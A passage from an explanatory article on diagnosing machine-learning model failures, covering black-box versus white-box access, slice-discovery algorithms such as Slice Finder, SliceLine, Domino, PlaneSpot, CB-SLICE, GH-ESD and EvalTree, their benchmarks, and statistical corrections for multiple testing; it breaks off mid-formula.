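# Black-box and white-box diagnosis of AI models: testing behaviour on subsets of data or inspecting internals

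## Two ways to look for a model's failures

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers until its answers fit a set of examples. Developers then usually sum up the result in one figure, the share of test examples that the model gets right. A model with a high score can still fail badly on one kind of input. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) reports that a popular model for sorting text into positive and negative, trained only on English sentences, consistently called Spanish product reviews negative. The dataset labelled each review as positive or negative but did not record its language, so a routine score would not have shown the problem.

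Diagnosis is the search for a model's failures, and it can be broadly divided into black-box and white-box methods. Black-box diagnosis uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The investigator runs the model on many examples and checks where the answers are wrong. White-box diagnosis uses the numbers inside the model, namely its weights, activations and gradients. The terms come from security and software testing.

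### What an average hides

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, such as photographs taken at night or reviews in Spanish. A slice whose members are people is usually called a subgroup.

Take an invented classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a bird. It is right on 920 of 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 92%. Suppose that 100 of the images show open sky with no bird in it, and that the classifier reports a bird in 40 of them. (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, illustrate their work with a similar bird detector.)

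| Part of the test set | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky without a bird | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40% |
| Everything else | 900 | 860 | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| All images | 1,000 | 920 | 92% | 8% |

A tenth of the images accounts for half of the 80 errors. A developer who sees only the overall accuracy of 92% cannot tell this classifier from one that is 92% accurate on every kind of photograph. Failures on smaller slices are even harder to notice. If only ten of the 1,000 images showed empty sky and the classifier got all ten wrong, those errors would lower its overall accuracy by one percentage point.

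The error gap is the error rate inside a slice minus the error rate on a stated comparison set. The comparison matters because, as *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) points out, a high error rate in a slice may only mean that the model is bad everywhere. The gap also depends on which comparison set is used. For empty skies, it is 40 − 8 = 32 points against all 1,000 images and 35.6 points against the other 900. The gap against all the data equals the gap against the rest multiplied by the share of the data outside the slice (35.6 × 0.9 = 32), so the two figures differ more for larger slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare a slice with the data outside it, and for the models they trained they required a ten-point shortfall in accuracy. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compare a slice with all the data.

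In the bird example, somebody already knew to look at empty skies, but often nobody knows which subset to check. Loan applicants can be grouped by occupation if their spreadsheet has a column for it, but an image file has no label for "sky without a bird". Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices with high error that nobody has labelled beforehand. The members of a slice must also share something a person can recognise. Otherwise the search could return the 80 misclassified images, which have an error rate of 100% but may have nothing in common.

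Even a recognisable subset can mislead. Suppose a search returns 50 pictures of empty sky and the classifier got 40 of them wrong. The error rate in that subset is 80%, but the rate for all pictures of empty sky is only 40%. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) argues that slice discovery methods in general look for areas of failure without checking that they have gathered every example with the property, and that a model that does badly on the subset often does not do badly on the complete slice. On that view, slice discovery produces hypotheses that should be tested on complete slices.

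The testing needs held-out data, meaning examples used neither to train the model nor to choose the slice under examination. Excluding the training examples is standard practice because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* notes, deep networks fit them almost perfectly, so mistakes there carry little information about how the model handles new data. People more easily forget to exclude the examples that suggested the slice. A program that searches 1,000 images for the worst subset will find some subset that looks bad by chance, so the slice must be checked on new images. Eyuboglu and colleagues score search methods by having each one find slices in one part of the data and then apply them to another part.

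### What each investigator holds

Black-box diagnosis uses a table in which each row holds one example's input, the correct answer and the model's output. *Boxer* (Gleicher, Barve and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for comparing classifiers that needs only this table, so it works on classifiers of any type. With a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is text, and a person may have to judge whether the text is right. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from GPT-5. Asked whether London or Montreal is further north, the model answered Montreal. Asked whether a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris means going north or south, it answered south. Both answers are wrong, and they suggest a slice of questions where the colder city is further south, though two answers are far too few to establish it.

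White-box diagnosis examines the inside of the network. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Activations are the numbers a network computes at an intermediate layer for a given input. Unlike the weights, they change with every image. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the last hidden layer produces 512 activations per image, so 1,000 test images yield 512,000 numbers, with no description of what each one represents.

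An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, so that similar inputs lie close together. Activations can serve as embeddings. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the embedding of a redwood is similar to that of a sequoia and less similar to that of a coconut palm.

A gradient is a list of slopes. Each slope measures how fast one number, such as the classifier's score for "bird", would change if another number changed slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the bird score by about 0.002, the slope for that pixel is about 0.2. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. An investigator can also compute them for a photograph's pixels to see which parts of the photograph the score is most sensitive to.

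How much of this an outsider can see depends on the developer. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, who argue that auditors need more than outputs, distinguish these levels:

- Black-box access (outputs only): the investigator chooses inputs and sees what comes out.
- Grey-box access (partial): the investigator also sees some internal information, such as certain activations or the probabilities behind an output.
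- White-box access (full): the investigator can see weights, activations and gradients, and can train the model further.

Each level of access includes the one before it (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Definitions of the middle level, grey-box access, vary the most. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve such training for white-box access or a near equivalent. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system, with no view of the model's internals. A claim of grey-box testing therefore means little without a list of what the testers could see. Access also doesn't determine method, since a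 developer who has all of a model's weights can still do black-box diagnosis.

### Where, why, and what next

Someone diagnosing a model may want to know where it fails, why it fails there, or what it will do on untested inputs. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

The table for the bird classifier shows that it fails on 40% of empty skies, but not why. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe three common reasons a model fails on a slice. The slice may be rare in the training data. The correct answer may be correlated with something else in the pictures, as birds are with sky, so that the model comes to rely on that other feature (a known example is a radiology model that relies on chest drains to spot collapsed lungs). Or the training labels may contain more mistakes in the slice than elsewhere. Any of these could produce the same 60% accuracy, but they need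 different fixes. For example, adding more photographs of empty sky will not help much if half of them are mislabelled.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, criticise earlier search methods because some return a slice without a cause, and others add a description from a separate language model that has no connection to how the diagnosed model reached its answers. A caption such as "empty sky" may describe the slice correctly without being evidence that the sky causes the error. A counterfactual edit, a controlled change to an input made to see whether the output changes, gives stronger evidence. For example, one could replace the sky with forest, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and check whether the classifier still reports a bird.

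Failures on untried inputs are harder to find. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that one training procedure can produce models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It got 94.0% of held-out posts right, but only 57.3% of web pages they had collected separately about the same subjects. The web pages were split equally between the two classes, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A second version, trained after they had removed many features that would not generalize, did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have favoured the version that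 did worse on the web pages. The held-out posts came from the same collection as the training posts and shared its quirks. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Where the two approaches overlap

Ribeiro and colleagues exposed that quirk without opening the classifier. Their method, LIME, needs only a model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. To explain the answer for one post, it makes many altered copies of the post with random sets of words missing, runs each copy through the classifier and records the answer. It then fits a simple weighted sum, with one term per word, to those answers. Writing *f* for the classifier, *g* for the simple sum and π(*z*) for the closeness of copy *z* to the original post, LIME looks for the *g* that keeps the total of

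π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

small while using no more than a set number of words. The weights in *g* are a feature attribution, a score for each part of the input that estimates how much it influenced the output. For the newsgroup classifier they picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. An explanation like this covers a single decision. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call that local interpretability, as against the global kind, where a person can follow the model's whole logic.

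White-box methods can also produce the typical result of a black-box study, a group of examples with high error. The search by d'Eon and colleagues that turned up the Spanish reviews used the diagnosed model's own activations. It took the 768 numbers that the model computed for each review at its final hidden layer and looked for a region of that space where the model did badly. Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, uses only the diagnosed model's predictions and groups inputs by embeddings from a separate model that places images and text in one space. Konforti and colleagues rely most on the diagnosed model's internals. They work with networks that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use those predictions to reach an answer such as "melanoma". That lets them group errors by the concept that went wrong, but only in a network with this design.

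### Direct measurement against interpretation

Although the methods overlap, they produce different kinds of evidence. An error rate on a slice directly measures the behaviour one cares about. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, partly because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice and the auditor can get them for any type of model. That assurance is strongest for the inputs the auditor tried, and the newsgroup classifier shows how quickly it can weaken for others. Auditors cannot test every possible input. Thirty yes-or-no properties of a photograph define more than a billion combinations, of which 1,000 test images can cover at most 1,000. Charnock and colleagues describe the same limit for large language models, where sampling cannot efficiently cover the possible inputs and results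 depend on which techniques the evaluator uses.

Inspecting a model's internals might reveal failures that the available data doesn't show. An investigator who could show that the bird score depends on activations that respond to expanses of blue would expect mistakes on swimming pools and painted ceilings, even if no test image contained either. But this prediction depends on interpreting the activations correctly. Google warns in its glossary that it is very hard for humans to work out what each number in an embedding means, and that the numbers change whenever someone retrains the model, even on identical data. To check the interpretation, the investigator would have to collect pictures of swimming pools and run them through the classifier, which is a black-box test.

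## Algorithms that search for failing subsets

Search algorithms help developers find subsets of data on which a model fails when they don't yet suspect a particular subset. A developer who already suspects that a model fails on pictures of swimming pools can collect such pictures and count the errors. How a search algorithm works depends mainly on whether the data already come with descriptions.

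### Combinations of known attributes

A table of people might record each person's sex, education and occupation. Each value defines a slice, such as people with doctorates, and so does each combination of values, such as men with doctorates. The difficulty is that fourteen columns with ten possible values each allow about 380 trillion combinations, including those that leave some columns out.

Slice Finder, the algorithm in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, starts with the simplest slices. It takes every slice defined by a single value and compares it with the rest of the data. The comparison uses the model's loss, a measure of error that also depends on confidence, so that a confident wrong answer adds more loss than a hesitant one. Writing *L* for average loss and σ² for the variance of the losses, Slice Finder computes an effect size:

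√2 × (*L*(slice) − *L*(rest)) / √(σ²(slice) + σ²(rest))

An effect size of 1 means that the average losses of the two groups are about one standard deviation apart. The paper's example is a classifier that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.45 for people in professional occupations, but men had the larger effect size (0.28 against 0.18). This is because men were compared with women, whose average loss was only 0.22, while professionals were compared with everyone else, whose average loss works out to about 0.33.

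Slice Finder reports a slice if the effect size exceeds a threshold and the difference passes a statistical test. Testing many slices produces false findings, so the algorithm includes a correction for them. It adds a second condition, then a third, only to slices that have not qualified, and stops when it has as many slices as the user requested. The reported slices therefore have few conditions and are easy to read.

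To test Slice Finder on slices known to be bad, the researchers picked slices at random and flipped about half of the labels inside them. Slice Finder recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which divides the data into groups that do not overlap and so can return at most one of two overlapping slices. Both did far better than clustering, which groups similar rows without regard to the model's errors. On the real datasets, the clusters had an average effect size of around zero, so a group of similar rows is not necessarily one on which the model fails.

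Stopping at the first bad slice has a cost. Once Slice Finder has reported people with doctorates, it never examines self-employed people with doctorates, for whom the model may be much worse. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, make this objection and replace the separate rules with one score:

score = α × (*e*(slice) / *e*(all) − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n*(all) / *n*(slice) − 1)

*e* is the average error and *n* is the number of examples. The first bracket raises a slice's score if it has more errors than average, the second lowers the score if the slice is small, and α sets the balance between them. The whole dataset always scores zero.

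Suppose the dataset in the bird example records each photograph's background. The 100 photographs with empty-sky backgrounds have an error rate of 40%, five times the overall 8%, and make up a tenth of the data. The first bracket is therefore 4 and the second is 9. With α = 0.95, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, the score is 3.8 − 0.45 = 3.35. With α = 0.6 it is 2.4 − 3.6 = −1.2, and the search would not report the slice. With equal weights (α = 0.5), no slice can score above zero, because it would have to contain more errors than the entire dataset.

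A score that rewards high error rates can favour tiny slices. A slice of ten photographs, all misclassified, would score 5.98 at α = 0.95, well above the slice of empty skies. SliceLine therefore sets a minimum size, by default 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

The score also lets the search skip most combinations without examining them. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove members, so its size and total number of errors cannot grow, but its error rate can. The search therefore cannot drop a slice just because its error rate is low. Instead, it calculates the highest score that any smaller slice within it could reach. Suppose 200 of the bird photographs were taken at night and the classifier got eight of them wrong. The highest possible score would be 0.51, from a further condition that picked out 32 night photographs including all eight errors. If the user wants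 only the worst slice and the search has already found empty skies, which scored 3.35, it can discard every combination that includes "night".

This pruning makes a large difference. Sagadeeva and Boehm ran the search on a table of 397 salaries, after doubling its rows and columns to add correlated columns. Without pruning or deduplication, the search ran out of memory after combinations of four conditions. With both, it handled a dataset of 192 million rows from the company Criteo, up to six conditions, in under 45 minutes on a computer cluster. Unlike Slice Finder, the algorithm is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices, but only up to the maximum number of conditions searched, which they had to limit to three or four for three of the datasets. Their experiments measured speed and pruning, not whether the slices were useful to a developer.

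Slice Finder and SliceLine are black-box methods because they need only the model's errors and a table of attributes. Neither can find a failure that depends on a property missing from that table.

### Images that nobody has described

Domino, a 2022 method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, doesn't need such columns. It groups images by their embeddings from a separate image-and-text model. For ordinary photographs, that model is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

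One could append the classifier's loss to each embedding and group the results with a standard clustering method. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often missed the failing slices, probably because a single number has little influence among so many others. Domino instead fits a mixture model, which treats every image as if it came from one of several clusters. Each cluster has a size, a region of embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. The fitting procedure adjusts all of these to make the following total as large as possible:

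Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*S*ⱼ) × P(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) × P(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^γ × P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^γ

For image *i*, *z* is the embedding, *y* is the correct label and *ŷ* is the prediction. P(*S*ⱼ) is the share of images in cluster *j*, and the other three terms are the probabilities of the image's embedding, label and prediction in that cluster. The inner sum runs over the clusters and the outer sum over the images.

The exponent γ sets how much weight labels and predictions get relative to visual similarity. Suppose clusters A and B are the same size and have the same mix of labels. An image's embedding is 100 times as probable in A as in B, but its prediction is three times as probable in B. With γ = 1, the image belongs to A by about 33 to 1. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor of three becomes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the image belongs to B by about 590 to 1. They advise lowering γ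 when the images within a slice seem to have nothing in common, and raising it when the slices contain few errors.

Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those in which the labels and predictions differ most. For example, a cluster would rank high if most of its images were labelled "no bird" but the classifier predicted a bird for most of them.

To name a cluster, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the most common class in the cluster. For the cluster of empty skies, this removes what is typical of birdless photographs in general and leaves what is distinctive about the cluster. Domino then picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference. For one set of photographs, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

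Eyuboglu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,235 settings, most using photographs and the rest chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. Each contains a dataset, a model trained on it and at least one labelled slice where the model does badly. They used the three causes described earlier, rarity, correlation and wrong labels, to produce the failures. In 2022 Domino recovered 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of settings. On photographs, the right name was among its top ten phrases about half the time.

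Two other benchmark results suggest that the complexity of Domino's mixture model is worthwhile only for some kinds of slice. On slices caused by a correlation, a simple baseline that only sorts images by correct label and prediction beat the mixture model. In the bird example, this baseline would return all the images where the classifier wrongly reported a bird, and if most of those are empty skies, a developer needs nothing more elaborate. But on rare and mislabelled slices of photographs, the mixture model scored about twice as high as the next-best method.

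Eyuboglu and colleagues also kept the clustering fixed and replaced the outside embeddings with the diagnosed classifier's own activations. Precision on photographs fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The drop was much smaller for slices caused by a correlation. This makes sense because a classifier that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs probably represents drains in its activations. A classifier that fails on night photographs because it was trained on few of them may have no activations that separate night from day.

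### A flat map of the model's activations

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) got good results from activations in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Their method, PlaneSpot, takes the final hidden layer's activations for all images of one class and compresses them to two coordinates per image. The compression technique came from biology, where researchers used it to identify cell types. PlaneSpot then adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, clusters the points and ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 40 errors scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, so it ranks above a cluster of ten images that are all wrong, which scores 1 × 10 = 10.

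To test it, Plumb and colleagues made images of simple shapes and trained classifiers to report whether a square was present. They mislabelled all the training images that had certain combinations of features, so the classifiers learned to fail on images with those combinations. Accuracy was near zero on these planted failures and about 99% elsewhere, so the researchers knew all the failures there were to find. A planted failure counted as found if the groups with at least 80% of their images from that failure together contained at least 80% of the failure's images. They repeated the test on photographs from the public dataset COCO, with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

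| Method | Where its embeddings come from | Failures found, shapes | Failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The diagnosed classifier | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | The diagnosed classifier | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | A separately trained classifier | 43% | 9% |

Spotlight, the method d'Eon and colleagues used to find the Spanish reviews, uses the same kind of activations as PlaneSpot, yet PlaneSpot found more than three times as many failures on photographs. The source of the embeddings evidently matters less than what the method does with them. Spotlight did better than Domino on the coloured shapes but worse on photographs. Plumb and colleagues attributed part of this change to Domino's use of CLIP, whose training images probably resembled the photographs more than the coloured shapes. Neither study supports a general rule that searches work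 better with or without the diagnosed model's internals.

Every method did worse when a model had several failures. Much of the decline came from merging two planted failures into one group, which would lead a developer to look for one cause instead of two. Most methods also did worse on narrow failures, such as elephants with people, than on broad ones, such as zebras. Plumb and colleagues point out that the Domino benchmark planted only one failure per model, so its results may be too optimistic for models with several.

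### Slices built from the model's own concepts

Konforti and colleagues show that captions from an outside model can mislead a developer about why the diagnosed model fails. For one group of misclassified women's faces, the top keywords for explaining the errors included "man" from Domino and "native" from another captioning method.

Their own method, CB-SLICE, published in 2026, works only on networks that reach their answers through named concepts. It starts from the examples that such a network misclassified and proceeds in three steps:

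1. Set each concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measure how far the network's answer shifts. Keep the concepts that shift it most.
2. Cluster the errors by the network's scores for those concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones.
3. Change each concept again and measure how far the example's membership of its cluster shifts. The concepts with the largest effect become the description of the slice.

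The score in the first step, for a concept that the network considers present with probability *c*, is

(1 − *c*) × D(*y*₀ ‖ *y*) + *c* × D(*y*₁ ‖ *y*)

where *y* is the network's original set of class probabilities, *y*₀ and *y*₁ are the probabilities after someone has switched the concept off or on, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This is a kind of counterfactual edit, made inside the network instead of in the photograph.

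On four datasets with known failures, CB-SLICE scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on Precision@10, the fraction of the ten examples best fitting a discovered slice that belong to the known slice. Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86 on the same networks. Another method matched CB-SLICE only once.

Concepts can help explain why a network fails on a subset. Waterbirds is a dataset in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, so classifiers often fail on land birds photographed over water. A search that returned only "land birds on water" would be incomplete, because the network classified about 80% of those photographs correctly. CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the network had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds, and the combination of medium size and a lake pushed the network towards the wrong answer.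 In a different dataset, where the task was to add two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE found that the network systematically read a 3 on the right as a 2, an error that nobody had deliberately introduced.

The comparison with Domino was uneven, however, because CB-SLICE could select the relevant properties from a list of concepts, while Domino had to discover them from images. The list included the attributes that defined the known slices: the background in Waterbirds, hair colour and make-up in a dataset of faces, and the colour red in the digit task. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that CB-SLICE may do worse when the list leaves out the relevant property.

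The link to the cause is also less direct than it looks. The first step counts any large shift in the answer, even one that does not correct the mistake, and the third step measures what the examples in a cluster have in common, not what produced the errors. CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified examples, so a developer must also count the correctly classified ones to know the slice's error rate, as the land birds on water show.

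### Descriptions first, examples second

Domino groups images and then looks for words to describe each group. Some newer methods start with the descriptions, because language models can now write them and judge which examples fit.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture. A detector may find twenty objects correctly and miss one bicycle because a person is standing in front of it. Labelling the whole picture as an error doesn't show which object the detector missed, so GH-ESD treats each object or mistaken box as a separate example.

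In GH-ESD, a language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, using its general knowledge of the task and captions of image regions. A second model, which accepts both images and text, scores how well each object fits each condition by its probability of answering "yes" relative to "no". GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors are more common among objects that fit it better. For example, if the condition is being behind a person, the tested model should miss bicycles that are clearly behind a person more often than those that are only arguably so.

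The program sorts the objects by score, slides a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. A condition passes if the slope of the steepest line exceeds a threshold. This rule is fairly lenient, because one steep stretch is enough even if the errors do not rise across the whole range. Zhang and colleagues also tried a test that required a strong and statistically significant rank correlation, which worked about equally well.

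GH-ESD was tested on its creators' own benchmark, for which annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to descriptions. It reached a Precision@10 of 0.73 on detection, compared with 0.63 for the strongest competitor, HiBug2. HiBug2 has a model attach tags to every object and then searches combinations of the tags, much as Slice Finder searches columns. It returned 3,666 slices, of which a language model judged 36% relevant to a known failure. GH-ESD returned 102 slices, of which 74% were judged relevant. Tags also lose information about relations. For example, "bicycle" and "occluded" do not record that a person is in front of the bicycle.

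Most of GH-ESD's score came from general knowledge. Conditions that the language model proposed from the task description alone scored 0.62, while conditions drawn from the images alone scored 0.21. Anyone who knows what makes objects hard to see can evidently predict many detector failures, and a language model can easily list them. Failures peculiar to one dataset are harder to propose, and a developer is least likely to think of them unaided.

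Zhang and colleagues also tested whether one discovered slice was useful. They started with a detector that had an average precision (a standard score for detectors, out of 100) of 27.2 on bicycles. Further training on all the bicycle images in COCO raised the score to 28.6. When they gave extra weight to images matching "bicycle partially occluded by a person", it rose to 33.6. The gain suggests that the description identified a real weakness, though the test covered only one kind of object and one slice.

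*EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses descriptions to reorganise an existing benchmark for language models. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, without mentioning the question's content. Another model turns these descriptions into embeddings, and a clustering program repeatedly divides them into smaller groups, down to single questions. The language model then names each group by summarising the skills within it. This produces a tree with the whole benchmark at the top and narrower skills lower down.

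EvalTree next counts the diagnosed model's correct answers in each group and tests whether its accuracy is significantly below a level the user chooses. Suppose the level is 60% and a group has 40 questions, and the model got 15 right. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly less than 1% of the time, so the group fails the test. But EvalTree reports a failing group only if each of its immediate subgroups with enough questions also fails. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, the search continues downwards, and EvalTree may report abstract algebra instead. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of groups they test, and leave users to allow for it when choosing the level.

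The language model GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements in MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems, but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that require trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues generated training data for the weaknesses that EvalTree found, and this data improved a model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data for mathematics in general did.

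EvalTree builds its tree from the questions alone and uses the diagnosed model's answers only afterwards. Every model therefore gets the same tree, and a failure that doesn't match any one skill may not appear in it. For example, GPT-5's mistakes about cities suggested a slice of questions where the colder city is further south. A description such as "comparing the latitudes of cities" would group those questions with ones where the colder city is further north, and a good score on the northern cases could hide a bad score on the southern ones. Domino's mixture model avoids this problem by using the errors to form the groups, but the groups can be hard to describe.

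### What a benchmark of known failures can show

Almost all the scores above count how many failures a method recovered from an existing list, and these lists came from quite different sources.

| Method | Uses the diagnosed model's internals? | Source of the known failures |
|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder | No | Flipped labels in randomly chosen slices |
| SliceLine | No | None (tests of speed and pruning) |
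| Domino | No | Annotated subclasses in datasets altered to cause failures |
| PlaneSpot | Yes (activations and confidence) | Wrong training labels for chosen combinations of features |
| CB-SLICE | Yes (concept predictions) | Misleading correlations and rare groups in public or altered datasets |
| GH-ESD | No | Descriptions that three researchers wrote after studying detectors' errors |
| EvalTree | No | Simulated results with chosen weaknesses |

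If a method finds a real failure that is missing from the list, the benchmark counts it as a mistake or ignores it. This probably happened to Slice Finder, which was less accurate on the census data than on artificial data. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* attributes the difference to slices that may have been bad before anyone flipped a label. Zeng and colleagues point out that measuring whether a method found all of a model's weaknesses requires already knowing those weaknesses, which the method is supposed to find.

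Researchers have avoided this problem by making the list complete, but each way of doing so makes the test less like ordinary use. Eyuboglu and colleagues supplemented their trained classifiers with simulated predictions, placing errors at random outside the known slices. Plumb and colleagues used artificial shapes. Zhang and colleagues kept real photographs but corrected every error in the detector's output that did not belong to a listed slice. Every remaining error in such a dataset belongs to a listed slice, so a method that simply collects errors has an advantage it would not have with a real detector.

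When Plumb and colleagues planted failures by mislabelling photographs, the classifiers learned all the intended failures in only 65 of 90 cases, and the researchers excluded the other 25. They call it an open question whether failures planted this way resemble natural ones.

Precision@10 is also limited because it examines only ten examples. A search that returned ten misclassified photographs of empty sky would get a perfect score even if the classifier labelled most such photographs correctly.

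Scores from different studies also can't be compared directly. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino, whereas Konforti and colleagues report between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the network. Both studies looked for the same two slices, but Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where the failing groups are rare, and chose the number of clusters by an automatic rule. A developer choosing between methods should therefore compare results within a single study, preferably one with data like their own.

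Low benchmark scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Domino missed almost two thirds of the slices in its 2022 benchmark, so a developer who ran it and found no problems could not conclude that the model had none. Eyuboglu and colleagues, who developed Domino, warn of this false sense of security. A high score shows that a method can find failures like those in the benchmark, but people tend to include failures they can already name.

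Plumb and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a list. A person looks at the group of images that a method has returned and writes down what they have in common, for example "zebras outside". The researchers then collect new images that fit the description and measure the model's error rate on them. The result depends partly on the person, who may misread a good group. But a method gets credit for finding failures that nobody had labelled, and the researchers check the description on new images instead of the ones that suggested it. The test still cannot count the failures that a method missed.

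## Statistics and theory: which subset findings to believe

Simple arithmetic shows how easily a search can find slices that look bad only by chance. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10% on every kind of photograph. A slice of 25 photographs should then contain two or three errors, but about 10% of such slices will contain five or more, at least twice the expected rate. If a developer checks 40 slices of that size with no photographs in common, the probability that at least one looks this bad is

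1 − 0.902⁴⁰ ≈ 98%,

where 0.902 is the probability that a single slice has four errors or fewer. On average, about four of the 40 slices will look this bad. Larger slices are much less misleading. In a slice of 250 photographs, an error rate of 20% or more would arise by chance less than once in 50,000 times.

The search algorithms examine far more than 40 slices. Slice Finder corrects for this, but SliceLine, Domino and PlaneSpot only rank what they find, so someone still has to decide which of the top-ranked slices are real.

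### Correcting for the number of slices

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the slice were no different from the rest of the data. It is about 0.10 for five errors in 25 photographs and about 0.002 for eight. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, but a developer who tests 40 ordinary slices at that level can expect up to two false findings, a problem known as multiple testing.

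The most common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which makes the threshold depend on how many slices look bad:

1. Rank the slices from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank *r* with *q* × *r* / *L*, where *L* is the number of slices and *q* is the share of false findings the developer will accept.
3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is no larger than this limit, and report every slice up to that rank.

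With 40 slices and *q* = 0.10, the limits for the first four ranks are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.009 and 0.0095, and all the others are above 0.1. The third is above its limit, but the fourth is below its limit, so the procedure reports all four. It would report a slice with five errors in 25 only if the other 39 slices had p-values at least as low. If no other slice had a low p-value, a slice would need eight errors in 25 to be reported.

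The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the share of findings that are false, averaged over many repeated audits. The guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or to depend on each other only in certain ways. Slices often overlap, as "night" and "night with snow" do, so their p-values are not independent. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, proved that the guarantee still holds for overlapping groups in large samples if each outcome is either right or wrong and the auditor knows the comparison rate in advance.

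Even with corrected p-values, the measured error gap for the worst of 40 slices is probably too large, because that slice was probably unlucky as well as bad. Checking the slice on held-out data solves both problems. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026), which concerns subgroups that respond differently to a treatment, notes that splitting the data gives valid results without further assumptions, but that the smaller samples make real effects easier to miss. Effects in small slices are the easiest to miss. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) warns that estimates for small or very specific subgroups can change from one split of the data to another, and recommends checking whether the pattern survives when the smallest groups are left out.

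### Comparing real properties with shuffled ones

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine a correction for multiple testing with a held-out check. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. The auditor must fix the rule for choosing these properties before looking at the errors. The auditor then divides the examples into a discovery set and a held-out set. In the discovery set, the auditor calculates the error gap between examples with and without each property.

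To see how large an error gap can arise by chance, JANUS creates decoys by randomly shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the examples. If 30 questions were long, the decoy labels 30 random questions "long". Any error gap for a decoy is therefore due to chance.

JANUS then looks for a threshold τ that many real properties reach and few decoys do. For each candidate threshold it estimates the share of false findings as

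(*L* / *K*) × *D*(τ) / *R*(τ).

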